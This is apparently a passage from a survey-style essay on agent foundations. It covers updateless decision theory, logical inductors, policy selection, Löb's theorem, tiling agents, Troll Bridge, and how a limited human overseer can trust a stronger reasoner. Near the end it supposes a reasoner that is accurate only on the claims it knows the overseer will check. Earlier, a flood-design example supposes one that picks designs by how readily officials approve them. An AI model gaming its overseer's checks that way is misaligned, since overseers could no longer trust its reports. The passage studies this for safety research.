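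The actual situation is worse, because the later self will hold a probability for every statement it has considered. Demski and colleagues treat this whole belief state as the agent's observation. A sentence describing the state in full would be longer than any sentence the agent has an opinion about so far, so the early agent may have no view at all on the events its policy is supposed to cover. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra consistency rules for these oversized sentences. Demski and colleagues think his proposal solves the size problem, though several other problems remain.

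### Prices for unproved statements

Standard probability theory offers little help with the digit of pi, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. The usual defence of this requirement is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell the agent a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Demski and colleagues reply that the bookmaker would be relying on inferences the agent has not yet made, and that anybody can take money from someone who knows less. It is more reasonable to require that the agent not be easy to exploit.

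*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes this demand precise with an imagined stock market. Each mathematical statement φ is a share worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for φ on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow process of deduction proves more theorems each day. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from it. Traders may use any strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

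Suppose the agent priced every statement of the form "this digit of pi is odd" at 70 cents until somebody calculated the digit, and half of the digits turned out to be odd. A trader who sold one share in each statement would gain an average of 20 cents per share, and the profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore move such prices towards 50 cents, unless traders have found a quick way to predict the digits better than chance. It learns suitable odds without a proof about any particular digit.

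*Logical Induction* (2016), a fuller paper by the same researchers, shows how a computer can run such a market. The algorithm works through the possible trading strategies, adding more each day. It gives each strategy a limited budget and adds up their orders as if they came from a single trader. It then searches for prices at which that trader could gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. The method is far too slow for practical use.

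*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes how these prices help an agent. Some earlier programs for playing games against each other were designed to try to prove that their opponent would cooperate, and they either succeeded before their budget ran out or failed. With a logical inductor, a program can assign a probability to its opponent cooperating and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

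A logical inductor's guarantees apply only in the long run. A profitable strategy may take a long time to enter the market and longer to move the prices, and until then the inductor's beliefs can be almost anything. This is a serious problem for an updateless agent, because it acts on its starting beliefs.

### Letting a short calculation direct a long one

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) avoids relying on the very first beliefs by using the same inductor at two stages. Let n be the total number of steps the agent can run, and let f(n) be a much smaller number.

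1. The agent runs the inductor for f(n) steps and pauses.
2. It considers a limited set of policies. Each is a program that takes in the prices of a later stage and returns an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prices it has reached so far.
3. It resumes the inductor and runs it to step n.
4. It feeds the new prices into the chosen policy and carries out the action that comes back.

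In symbols, with Πₙ for the set of policies it considers,

$$\pi=\arg\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_n}E_{f(n)}[u\mid\text{the agent uses }\pi'],\qquad \text{action}=\pi(\mathbb{P}_n).$$

The short run only has to estimate how well each program would do, not work out a response to every possible set of later prices. The agent meets a series of such problems, one for each n, and learns from how earlier choices turned out. It adds new policies slowly, so that it has time to learn what each is worth. It also occasionally tries one at random, because wrongly expecting a policy to do badly might otherwise keep it from ever finding out that the policy was good.

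The policies can also be short. Demski's earlier post, *Predictable Exploration* (2017), suggests writing them in terms of a few key beliefs. For example, in a game where two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, an agent's rule could be to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the probability it gives to the other player cooperating. The official could likewise decide in March that the builders will add steel piles if the reasoner's survey puts the chance of the clay failing above 5 per cent. She needs an opinion about how reliable such surveys are, but she does not need to foresee the result or understand how the reasoner reaches it.

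Policy selection handles counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, as long as f(n) steps are too few to calculate the digit. When the agent chooses its policy, both outcomes still seem possible to it, so paying has the higher expected utility. The agent keeps to that policy after calculating the digit.

A harder test is Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem. One box always holds 100 dollars. A predictor puts 1 million dollars in a second box if it expects the agent to take only that one, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent can take the second box alone or both boxes. In the usual version the predictor is much cleverer than the agent, but here it is weaker. It runs a logical inductor for m steps, where m is much smaller than n, so the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and find out what is in the second box before choosing.

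This extra power makes the agent much worse off. If it finds out first and then takes the best action, it takes both boxes whatever it has found, because that always adds 100 dollars. The predictor cannot follow the agent's long calculation, but over many rounds it learns that this agent takes both, so it leaves the second box empty and the agent gets only 100 dollars.

Suppose the agent instead chooses a policy at step f(n), with f(n) well below m. It does not yet know what is in the box, but it expects that the predictor will be able to repeat the short calculation the agent is about to finish. Given its probabilities at that stage, it expects 1 million dollars from a policy of taking one box and 100 dollars from a policy of taking both. It chooses the first, and the predictor works this out and fills the box. At step n the agent follows its policy and leaves the 100 dollars.

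The agent adapts to the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it predicts at least a 95 per cent chance that the agent will take one box, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95 per cent. If the predictor instead puts in 1,000,000q dollars, where q is the probability that the agent takes one box, the agent can expect 1,000,000q + 100(1 − q) dollars, which is highest when it always takes one box (q = 1).

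The agent gets the million because a weaker party can repeat the short calculation that fixed the agent's policy. A limited overseer could hope for a similar benefit from a reasoner whose conclusions she cannot fully evaluate, provided she could repeat the calculation that produced the rule for using those conclusions.

### How early to choose

The outcome then depends on f(n), and Demski admits that policy selection offers no guidance on how to set it. If the agent chooses too late, it already has knowledge it would have done better to ignore. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, it would already know what is in the box. If it chooses too early, its probabilities are nearly meaningless. An agent that has thought only briefly may still consider 91 as likely as not to be prime, and it would then pay real money for a reward it could receive only if 91 were prime.

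With a smaller f(n), the agent can handle puzzles about easier calculations but must take stranger possibilities seriously. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" for this reason, though he says it solves more problems than any rival trick he knew of. The method fails on Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which a proof about the agent's own reasoning stops it from crossing a safe bridge. *Predictable Exploration* proposes that an agent should decide at the earliest stage where it can do so sensibly, but concedes that nobody has said what "sensibly" means here.

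*Understanding Trust* gives part of an answer with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses a biased coin. The chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch several practice tosses before the one that counts. Whether it is better for the agent to use this evidence or ignore it depends on how Omega makes its prediction.

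Suppose Omega asks only what this agent would do after the practice tosses it really saw. If those tosses put the chance of heads at h, the policy of paying is worth

$$-10h+100(1-h)=100-110h,$$

which is positive when h is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The agent should estimate h from the evidence, pay if it is below 10/11 and refuse if it is above. With a uniform starting belief about the bias, nine practice tosses that all land heads put h at exactly 10/11, so the agent is indifferent. After a tenth head it should refuse.

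Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and on tails pays 100 dollars with the overall probability that the agent would have paid. If a sequence of practice tosses has probability s, a policy of paying after it costs at most 10s on average. The policy also raises the chance of the prize by s when the coin lands tails, which happens half the time, so it gains 50s on average. The agent should therefore ignore the evidence and pay after every sequence, even one with a hundred heads.

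The updateless agent thus uses a piece of information when Omega's prediction takes it as given, and ignores it otherwise. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a write-up of discussions with Demski, reaches a similar conclusion from another example. A first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a second bit matches it 75 per cent of the time. The agent receives 2 dollars if the second bit is 1, but only if it would have paid 1 dollar had that bit been 0. A policy of always paying is worth 50 cents on average. If Omega holds the first bit fixed when it imagines the alternative, the agent does better by looking at the first bit and being willing to pay only when it is 1, which is worth 62.5 cents on average. The agent should therefore learn everything the predictor holds fixed before choosing its policy.

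Demski and colleagues hope for a logically uncertain agent that acts as if it had updated wherever that helps, so that its poor early beliefs do little damage, but they have not found one. Demski and Martín Soto had earlier defined a version of UDT by adding conditions to logical induction, but *Understanding Trust* calls it "not a very good one".

### Doubts about updatelessness

Some sceptics question whether the logical puzzles make sense. To run counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi, Omega must work out what the agent would do if the digit were different. *Doubts about Updatelessness* argues that this has no clean answer, because an inductor's traders calculate pi by countless methods that depend on the rest of mathematics. To maintain the pretence that the digit is different, Omega would have to falsify more and more results, and eventually all of them. If it altered only the calculations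 it could recognise, two agents that behave alike in reality might receive different rewards because one of them calculates pi by an obscure method. On this view, the puzzles are about influencing a predictor's computation, and an agent need not care about mathematically impossible worlds.

A more serious doubt concerns learning. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) imagines an Omega that returns every week to ask an agent for $100 over the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 a week. The calculation is the same each time, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After ten years it has given up about $52,000 for the sake of a world it has always known is not the real one.

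Demski also imagines Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy that responds to evidence in the ordinary way. If an agent's starting beliefs give Lizard World a probability of 1 per cent and the reward is 10,000 dollars, the expected reward is 100 dollars. This is more than the 45 dollars expected from counterfactual mugging, so the agent refuses Omega on Earth. It keeps refusing even after a lifetime of evidence that Lizard World does not exist. An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn about an unfamiliar world, and broad beliefs will contain many such distractions.

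Critics also worry about what happens when two updateless agents meet. Suppose two agents want the same contract and each can insist or yield. An agent gains 10 if it insists and the other yields, gains nothing if it yields, and loses 50 if both insist. If one agent waits to see what the other does, the other can exploit it by insisting. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it learns anything. If each starts out 90 per cent confident that the other will yield, insisting looks worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than yielding, so both insist and each loses 50.

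Defenders reply that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information. It can learn anything, and its policy can depend on what it learns wherever its starting beliefs recommend this. This answers the charge of wilful ignorance, but the agent still depends on its starting beliefs. If it used all its later knowledge to decide which knowledge to act on, it would already have updated. To remain updateless, it has to make that decision using its starting beliefs, which may be a poor guide.

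*Coherent Care*, a later essay by Demski, argues for updatelessness but concedes this drawback. Some philosophers hold that updateless theories address which policy is best, while ordinary theories address which action is best. Demski rejects this division because he thinks of an agent as a set of decisions that serve a common purpose and should not work against each other. He would judge a decision procedure as a design, by how much it earns on average when put into a problem. By that test, paying in counterfactual mugging is correct. But the problem does not specify the starting beliefs, so the designer has to choose them, including which mathematical truths they contain.

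Choosing in advance matters when an overseer wants a reasoner to find out what she values. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) supposes that people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and that a machine will discover which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out what people value and acting on it is worth 95 on average, against 50 for always making rainbows, so an updateless machine learns what people want.

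The answer changes if people care equally about what the machine does and what it would have done had their values been different. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if they value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, an average of 100. Finding out which they value and making that is worth 100 or 90, an average of 95. So the updateless machine makes rainbows even after it has learned that people want puppies.

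*Geometric UDT* proposes choosing a policy by bargaining between the two hypotheses. If bargaining produces no agreement, the machine falls back on what an ordinary agent would do after learning the facts. Among policies that improve on this fallback, it picks the one with the largest product of the hypotheses' gains. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis with nothing instead of 90, so bargaining rules it out. Demski acknowledges a weakness in the method. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no policy can benefit both, so the product is zero and bargaining gives no reason to choose anything over the fallback. This would happen often with a very broad set of hypotheses.

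One commenter objected that if people care about both cases equally, the machine is right to make rainbows, which take fewer resources. Demski replied that this is true if the even odds represent what people want. If they represent ignorance about what people want, making rainbows risks a disaster that the machine could have avoided. The second description seems more accurate for an overseer who cannot state her own values, and it favours letting the reasoner learn.

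The bargaining proposal is one of several related compromises dating back to 2023. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page revised in 2026, says they aim to allow some changes to the starting probabilities without fully updating on evidence. In the original version, according to a comment that one of its authors left on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an agent would revise its starting beliefs when it became aware of new possibilities or thought further about how to set such beliefs. Under such a scheme, Lizard World would lose its influence only if reflection gave the agent grounds to lower Lizard World's starting probability.

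### What would have happened otherwise

An agent choosing a policy has to estimate what would happen under policies it will not adopt. These estimates are counterfactuals, and decision theorists disagree about what makes them correct. This problem is hardest for a computer program whose code determines its output, because if the code makes it refuse a payment, supposing that it pays contradicts a mathematical fact.

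Soares and Fallenstein favour logical counterfactuals. Suppose two identical programs must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. A program that treats its copy's choice as fixed finds that defecting always earns 1 more, so both defect and earn 1. A logical counterfactual instead supposes a different output from the shared code wherever it runs, so both programs' choices change together. Each program then compares earning 2 if both cooperate with earning 1 if both defect, and so both cooperate.

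Nobody has defined precisely what else should change when an agent supposes that its code returns something different. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged this gap in 2015, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes such suppositions, called logical counterfactuals, as lacking a proper mathematical definition. It replaces them with ordinary uncertainty about which program the agent is, so the agent can treat its own action as evidence about how similar agents will act.

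That is a form of conditional counterfactual, in which the agent asks what it should expect given the information that it acts in a certain way. Both formulas for UDT above work like this. Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* supports the conditional view by arguing that if an agent's counterfactual estimates differ from its conditional ones, somebody can sell it a set of bets that is sure to lose. However, a conditional estimate is undefined for any action the agent is certain it will not take.

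Demski therefore also considers a subjective account, in which counterfactual estimates would be a separate kind of belief that has to satisfy a few consistency rules, much as probabilities do. One rule is that if the agent takes an action, its estimate of what follows has to agree with what then happens. He would like rules that make these estimates match the conditional ones in real situations but let them differ in merely hypothetical ones. He has not worked out such rules, and he notes that none of the proposals in that essay deals with counterfactual mugging.

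An early chooser has to get different things right under each account. With a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, an agent could recognise the connection between its choice and the predictor's even after repeating the predictor's calculation. On the subjective account, the designer must supply not only the agent's starting beliefs but also sound estimates of such connections, or rules for learning them.

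On the conditional account, the result depends on when the agent chooses. At step f(n) in Agent Simulates Predictor, taking one box is still good evidence that the box is full. By step n the agent has seen the contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concludes that no single set of counterfactuals is correct. An agent sees a problem differently at each level of computation, and some early levels happen to show the connections that matter. An overseer who takes this view doesn't need a theory of what would be true if pi had different digits, but she has to fix the policy before the reasoner calculates the digits.

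## Trusting a reasoner whose conclusions cannot be predicted

An overseer who fixes a policy in advance still depends on the reasoning later used to apply it. If the official decides in March that the builders will add steel piles whenever the reasoner's survey puts the risk above 5 per cent, she has to trust the survey without knowing what it will find. She would not need it if she could predict the result, so her trust has to come from general knowledge of how the reasoner reaches its conclusions.

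### Predicting the result but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a character with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The difficulty is now named after Vinge. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one.

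The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making the same moves. Its programmers could not do this, but they knew that it searched for winning moves because they had written the search. As they improved the program, they became more confident that it would win, even though they were less able to predict its next move.

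One reader of the entry objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program on paper. That is true given enough time, but the person would then be running Deep Blue's program very slowly. The principle matters to an overseer who doesn't have time to do the computation.

Confidence that a reasoner will succeed does not come from predicting its individual moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this by comparing the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Her predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move to which she gave a 2 per cent chance, she concludes that the move has a strength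 she missed, whereas she would consider the same move by RandomBlue a blunder.

The flood design may likewise contain something the official did not expect, such as a gap in the embankment. If she has good grounds to think that the reasoner picks designs by how dry they keep the district, the gap suggests that it has found something better than she had in mind. The same gap in the same drawing should worry her if the reasoner picks designs by how readily officials approve them.

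Demski and Garrabrant discuss Vingean reflection, which is reasoning that justifies trust in an agent without predicting its particular actions. Standard decision theory is little help because it assumes an agent that can do every calculation. The first formal work therefore relied on proof. An agent might prove that its successor will do no harm without knowing what the successor will do.

### Löb's theorem

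*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building highly similar agents, and finds that the most straightforward way to base this approval on proofs fails. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows the problem in a simple design, which could control the flood gate.

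The gate program's default rule is to close the gate above four metres. The suggester, a clever component that nobody fully trusts, can propose a different action, but it must supply a proof, in some formal system T, that this action is at least as good as the default. The program checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid; otherwise it follows the default. An engineer who believes that T proves only true statements can trust this program without predicting any of its actions.

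The trouble starts when the program itself has to approve a successor of the same design, perhaps one with a faster suggester. Let φ(a) be the claim that action a is at least as good as the default, and let □φ(a) be the claim that T proves φ(a). The program can try the engineer's argument:

1. The successor will either follow the default or take some action a for which it has a proof of φ(a).
2. If it follows the default, it does no worse than the default.
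3. If it takes action a, then □φ(a) is true.
4. Whatever T proves is true, so φ(a) is true, and again the successor does no worse.

The engineer accepts step 4 because she believes in T. The program has to prove it inside T, as □φ(a) → φ(a) for every action a. Here it meets a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which applies to any formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic. With ⊢ for "proves",

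$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

In words, a system can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. To complete step 4, the gate program would therefore need to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default. That is false for any sensible default, which would be better than opening the gate during a flood.

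The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. It states that if T proves ψ, then φ is true:

$$\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to\varphi).$$

1. If T proves ψ, it can also check that proof, so it proves □ψ. From ψ and □ψ it then proves φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 1, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is exactly what ψ states, so T has proved ψ.
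4. T can check that proof too, so it proves □ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

If φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The gate program cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, a difficulty researchers call the Löbian obstacle. If its designers build step 4 into T as an axiom about T, T becomes inconsistent and proves every statement, including that any action is safe.

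The obstacle also affects trust between separate agents. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers an agent that knows another agent reasons correctly in the same system. If the first agent learns only that the second has proved a statement, it cannot act on that statement without seeing the proof.

The problem remains for agents with limited time and memory, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for them too. It also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and it proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

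### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too easily fails in the opposite way. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose only goal is to press a button, no matter when. It can press now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with its program unchanged. It reasons that if it waits, in the next moment it will either press the button or find a proof that it will press it later. Either way it will reach its goal, so it can safely wait. The same reasoning applies equally at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

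People can make the same mistake. Each duty engineer might skip the gate's monthly inspection, confident that the next one, who follows the same rules, will make sure it happens. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* attributed the mistake to the lack of a base case, a first fact on which the rest of the argument can build. Each agent's trust depends on the next agent's, and no agent has to press the button. With a deadline of thirty days, an agent that doesn't mind waiting would wait for twenty-nine days and then press it.

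Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle protects an agent from this paradox. An agent that uses standard set theory cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button at once. A remedy for the obstacle must therefore avoid bringing the paradox back. At least one attempt, a system by Christiano and colleagues that replaced proofs with probabilities, did bring it back, because almost the same argument for waiting worked there.

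Other remedies keep the proofs but change the formal system from one agent to the next. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a ladder of theories that starts with standard set theory, T₀. Each higher theory adds the assumption that everything the one below it proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agents reach T₀ and cannot justify another. Each successor may be faster than its predecessor but has weaker axioms.

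Fallenstein found an endless sequence of theories in which each can prove the next one reliable, so the rewrites never have to stop. These proofs cover only claims that a condition holds at every moment, where a computer could check any given moment. "The district stays dry" could be such a claim, because one flood would refute it, but "Someone will eventually press the button" is not, because no finite wait would. That restriction seems acceptable for many safety requirements, though not for an order to get something done.

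Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. But it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so a machine that continued unchanged might later approve the best possible action by luck. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing unchanged.

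### Agents with no wish to change themselves

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent might therefore avoid the obstacle if it only needs to consider its successor reliable, without proving it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) similarly suggests that a program that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments could raise its estimate after learning that a good argument exists, before seeing the argument. Löb's theorem does not seem to forbid this, but when the paper appeared, nobody knew in enough detail how such a program would work.

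Demski and colleagues turned Armstrong's observation into theorems, which they present as sketches. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time, so the properties repeat like tiles across a floor. Similarly, they say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are possible, and it differs from total trust, which concerns beliefs about quantities.

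Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, the updateless theory that chooses a whole policy at once. Imagine that the gate program controls a robot arm. One of its policies is to solder its own circuits at noon so that it will close the gate whenever the river reaches three metres. Another is to go through the same motions at noon without changing anything, and then to close the gate at three metres anyway. An outside observer could not tell the two apart. For any self-modifying policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that behaves identically from outside but modifies nothing. The theorem assumes what Demski and colleagues call Policy Fairness, which means that the world rewards policies only for their outward behaviour. It follows that

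$$E_p[u\mid \pi^*=\pi]=E_p[u\mid \pi^*=\mathrm{eff}(\pi)].$$

Every policy that modifies the agent therefore has an equally good alternative that leaves the agent unchanged, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Some such assumption is unavoidable, since any agent would have a reason to change in a world where agents were punished for staying the same. But the theorem explains little about trust, because the agent decides everything in a single calculation and never has to rely on a later self whose choice is unknown.

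UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time and does face this problem. Demski and colleagues first prove that it tiles by assuming that its separate choices never work against each other, and they find this unsatisfying because the assumption does nearly all the work. Their Theorem 3 requires the agent to reason about its own decision rule. Suppose that in the evening the gate program could wire in its response to tomorrow's reading, or it could leave that choice to its later self. By an assumption called Limited Self-Modification, the wiring can fix only one other response and cannot set off further modifications. The proof then compares the two options:

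1. Wiring in "close the gate" is worth exactly as much as an evening action that looks the same but changes nothing, followed by a later self that closes the gate of its own accord. This is Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best possible pair of an evening action and a morning response.
3. The program expects at least as much as the best pair is worth even if it knows only that the morning response will be the one from the best pair, and not which response that is. This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
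4. The program is certain that the response it would pick by considering the morning alone is the one from the best pair. This is Action Coordination.
5. The program is certain that in the morning it will pick the response it finds best. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure, and it means that the condition in step 3 adds nothing to what the program already believes.

The best ordinary evening action is therefore worth at least as much as the wiring. The program reaches this conclusion without predicting its morning response, as the Vingean principle requires.

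The argument depends mostly on steps 3 to 5. Action Coordination rules out cases like the red and green buttons, in which an agent that doubts its other choice can settle for the worse pair of choices. Knowledge of Decision Procedure is plausible for a program that can read its own code.

Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption Demski and colleagues doubt most. It requires an agent to know how good its choice will be before it knows the choice, which they compare to knowing the value of one's next chess move without knowing the move. They call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Suppose a full calculation would show that the best morning response is to half-close the gate, and that this is worth 90. Before finishing the calculation, the program might reasonably expect its best response to be worth about 60, but the assumption requires an estimate of at least 90. Without that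 requirement, wiring in the half-closed gate could look better than leaving the decision open.

They raise two more problems. First, the program must assign probabilities to its own probabilities, and the best framework they know for doing so without contradiction is too demanding to compute. Second, the limits on self-modification are severe. They expect to loosen these limits but not remove them, because a learning agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

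### How a logical inductor comes to trust itself

Demski and colleagues want to base a more realistic theorem on logical inductors, the market-based reasoners described in the previous section, which already have a form of trust that depends on experience. Suppose a fast procedure produces a stream of true mathematical statements with extremely long proofs. Traders could profit without limit from an inductor that kept underpricing these statements, so its price for each new one moves towards the full 1 dollar well before the proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

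An inductor also forms beliefs about its own future prices. In the long run, its price for a statement on day n matches the price it expects on a later day m. That alone is not trust. An inductor could give a statement a probability of 50 per cent while being sure that it will later calculate the answer and then believe the opposite. Its expected future price would still be 50 cents. Trust would require something like

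$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi\mid \mathbb{P}_m(\varphi)>p\big)\gtrsim p.$$

If the inductor learns that it will later give φ a probability above p, it should now give φ a probability of at least about p. This condition has the same form as total trust, and it replaces the rule □φ → φ, which Löb's theorem made useless.

The sharp version fails on sentences about their own price, such as "on day m, my price for this sentence will be below 80 cents". Given that the price will be above 80 cents, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a probability near zero. On day m, the price is in fact very close to 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a brain scanner and asks how confident you are that you will be less than 80 per cent confident of this very claim. Firm belief would make the claim false and firm disbelief would make it true, so your confidence settles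 so close to 80 per cent that you cannot tell which side the scanner will report.

The self-trust theorem therefore gives the inductor only a slightly blurred view of its later prices. A later price counts fully if it is clearly above p, and partially, depending on how far above, if it is only just above. If p is 80 cents and the blur is 2 cents wide, a price of 81 cents counts half. The awkward sentence has a later price so close to 80 cents that it hardly counts, and the contradiction disappears.

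*Logical Induction* extends the matching of present and future expectations to any quantity that a computation could settle. An inductor can therefore rely on a later self that has done far more work, even though it cannot reproduce that work. But this guarantee, like an inductor's others, holds only in the long run, so it does not show that the inductor is right to trust a particular conclusion its later self will reach.

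### Troll Bridge

An agent that reasons about its own reliability can also talk itself out of a good decision. In the puzzle known as Troll Bridge, which rests on results by Sam Eisenstat, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying away is worth nothing. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10, only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the bad reason is that the agent's own proof system is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and by default it stays away. *Troll Bridge* gives its reasoning:

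1. Suppose the agent crosses although it has a proof that crossing yields −10.
2. Its code lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing yields something better. Two conflicting proofs about an action it really takes mean that its system is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10.
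5. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields −10.

The agent avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. The puzzle developed from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, which challenged the idea that short proofs reveal what an action would lead to.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply was an analogy to chess, where a player has to work out what follows from a move without first assuming that only a madman would make it. Otherwise, her only reason for avoiding a good move may be that she avoids it.

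Caution is understandable in an agent that acts only on proofs, but a similar argument also stops an agent that weighs probabilities, which should be able to accept a tiny risk. To keep its estimates meaningful, this agent immediately takes any action it has assigned zero probability, and the troll counts that as a bad reason to cross. Like the proof-based agent, it becomes certain that crossing would end in an explosion. It would refuse the 10 even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001.

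Policy selection, in which the agent runs a short calculation to decide how it will use a longer one, does not help either. Such an agent occasionally tries a policy at random, and here the troll blows up the bridge on exactly those occasions. In the earlier puzzles, the calculation that would mislead the agent grew longer each round, so the agent could choose its policy before doing it. Here the argument against crossing stays essentially the same from round to round. The short calculation eventually becomes long enough to find that argument, however slowly it grows, and from then on the agent avoids the bridge. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives only a proof sketch of this result, which Demski had not checked in detail.

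A related agent that uses logical induction may cross for a long time, collecting 10 every round, before it finds the argument and stops. A program that learns only by trial and error, without proofs, can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough. An overseer who relies on past behaviour could not tell from a perfect record of crossings whether the reasoner was about to find an argument against the next one.

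### When a human has to trust a machine

The Löbian obstacle is least serious when a person is judging a machine from outside. It arises when an agent must prove, in its own system, that the same system is reliable. People do not demand such a proof of themselves. Mathematicians who accept a proof because Lean has checked it trust Lean's logic on other grounds, and the official's engineer can trust T in the same way. But her assurance covers only the program she examined. If that program builds successors, it has to approve them from inside, and the obstacle or the paradox can return.

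The gate program's design also suits a human overseer, because she needs to trust the checker and the default but not the suggester. She would have to define "at least as good" in T, which is feasible for a program's behaviour. It is much harder for an embankment on wet clay, where the result depends on whether the formula for expected damage matches the river.

The tiling theorems transfer less well to human oversight. Demski and colleagues list human trust in AI as one of four applications, and they ask whether people who built an AI according to a given proposal would later have reason to wish it were different. But their theorems assume that the earlier and later agents share the same starting probabilities and utility function, and that the earlier agent is certain of the rule by which the later one chooses. An overseer can't take any of this for granted. Deep Blue's programmers wrote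 its search, whereas a developer who trains a reasoner by reward has to infer from evidence how it selects its answers. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that builds a different agent, instead of relying on its own future self, also has to give it the right goals. Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

Hardy's trust in Ramanujan seems easier for the official to copy, since she can verify some of the reasoner's claims and extend her trust to the rest. The inductor's version of this trust works because slow deduction eventually settles every statement in the stream, so an unjustified price costs it money. Nothing comparable settles the reasoner's claim about a storm that may not arrive in the official's lifetime. The stream of theorems also does not depend on which ones the inductor will check first, but a reasoner that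 can tell which claims the official will check could be accurate about those and careless about the others.

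## How much a limited overseer's signals can convey

The official also has to convey what she wants through her checks, and the reasoner has to get anything they leave out from another source. A biased consultant's motives limit how much he can credibly tell the official, but there is a limit to how much she can tell the reasoner even if she and the reasoner are both honest.

### From an aim to a signal

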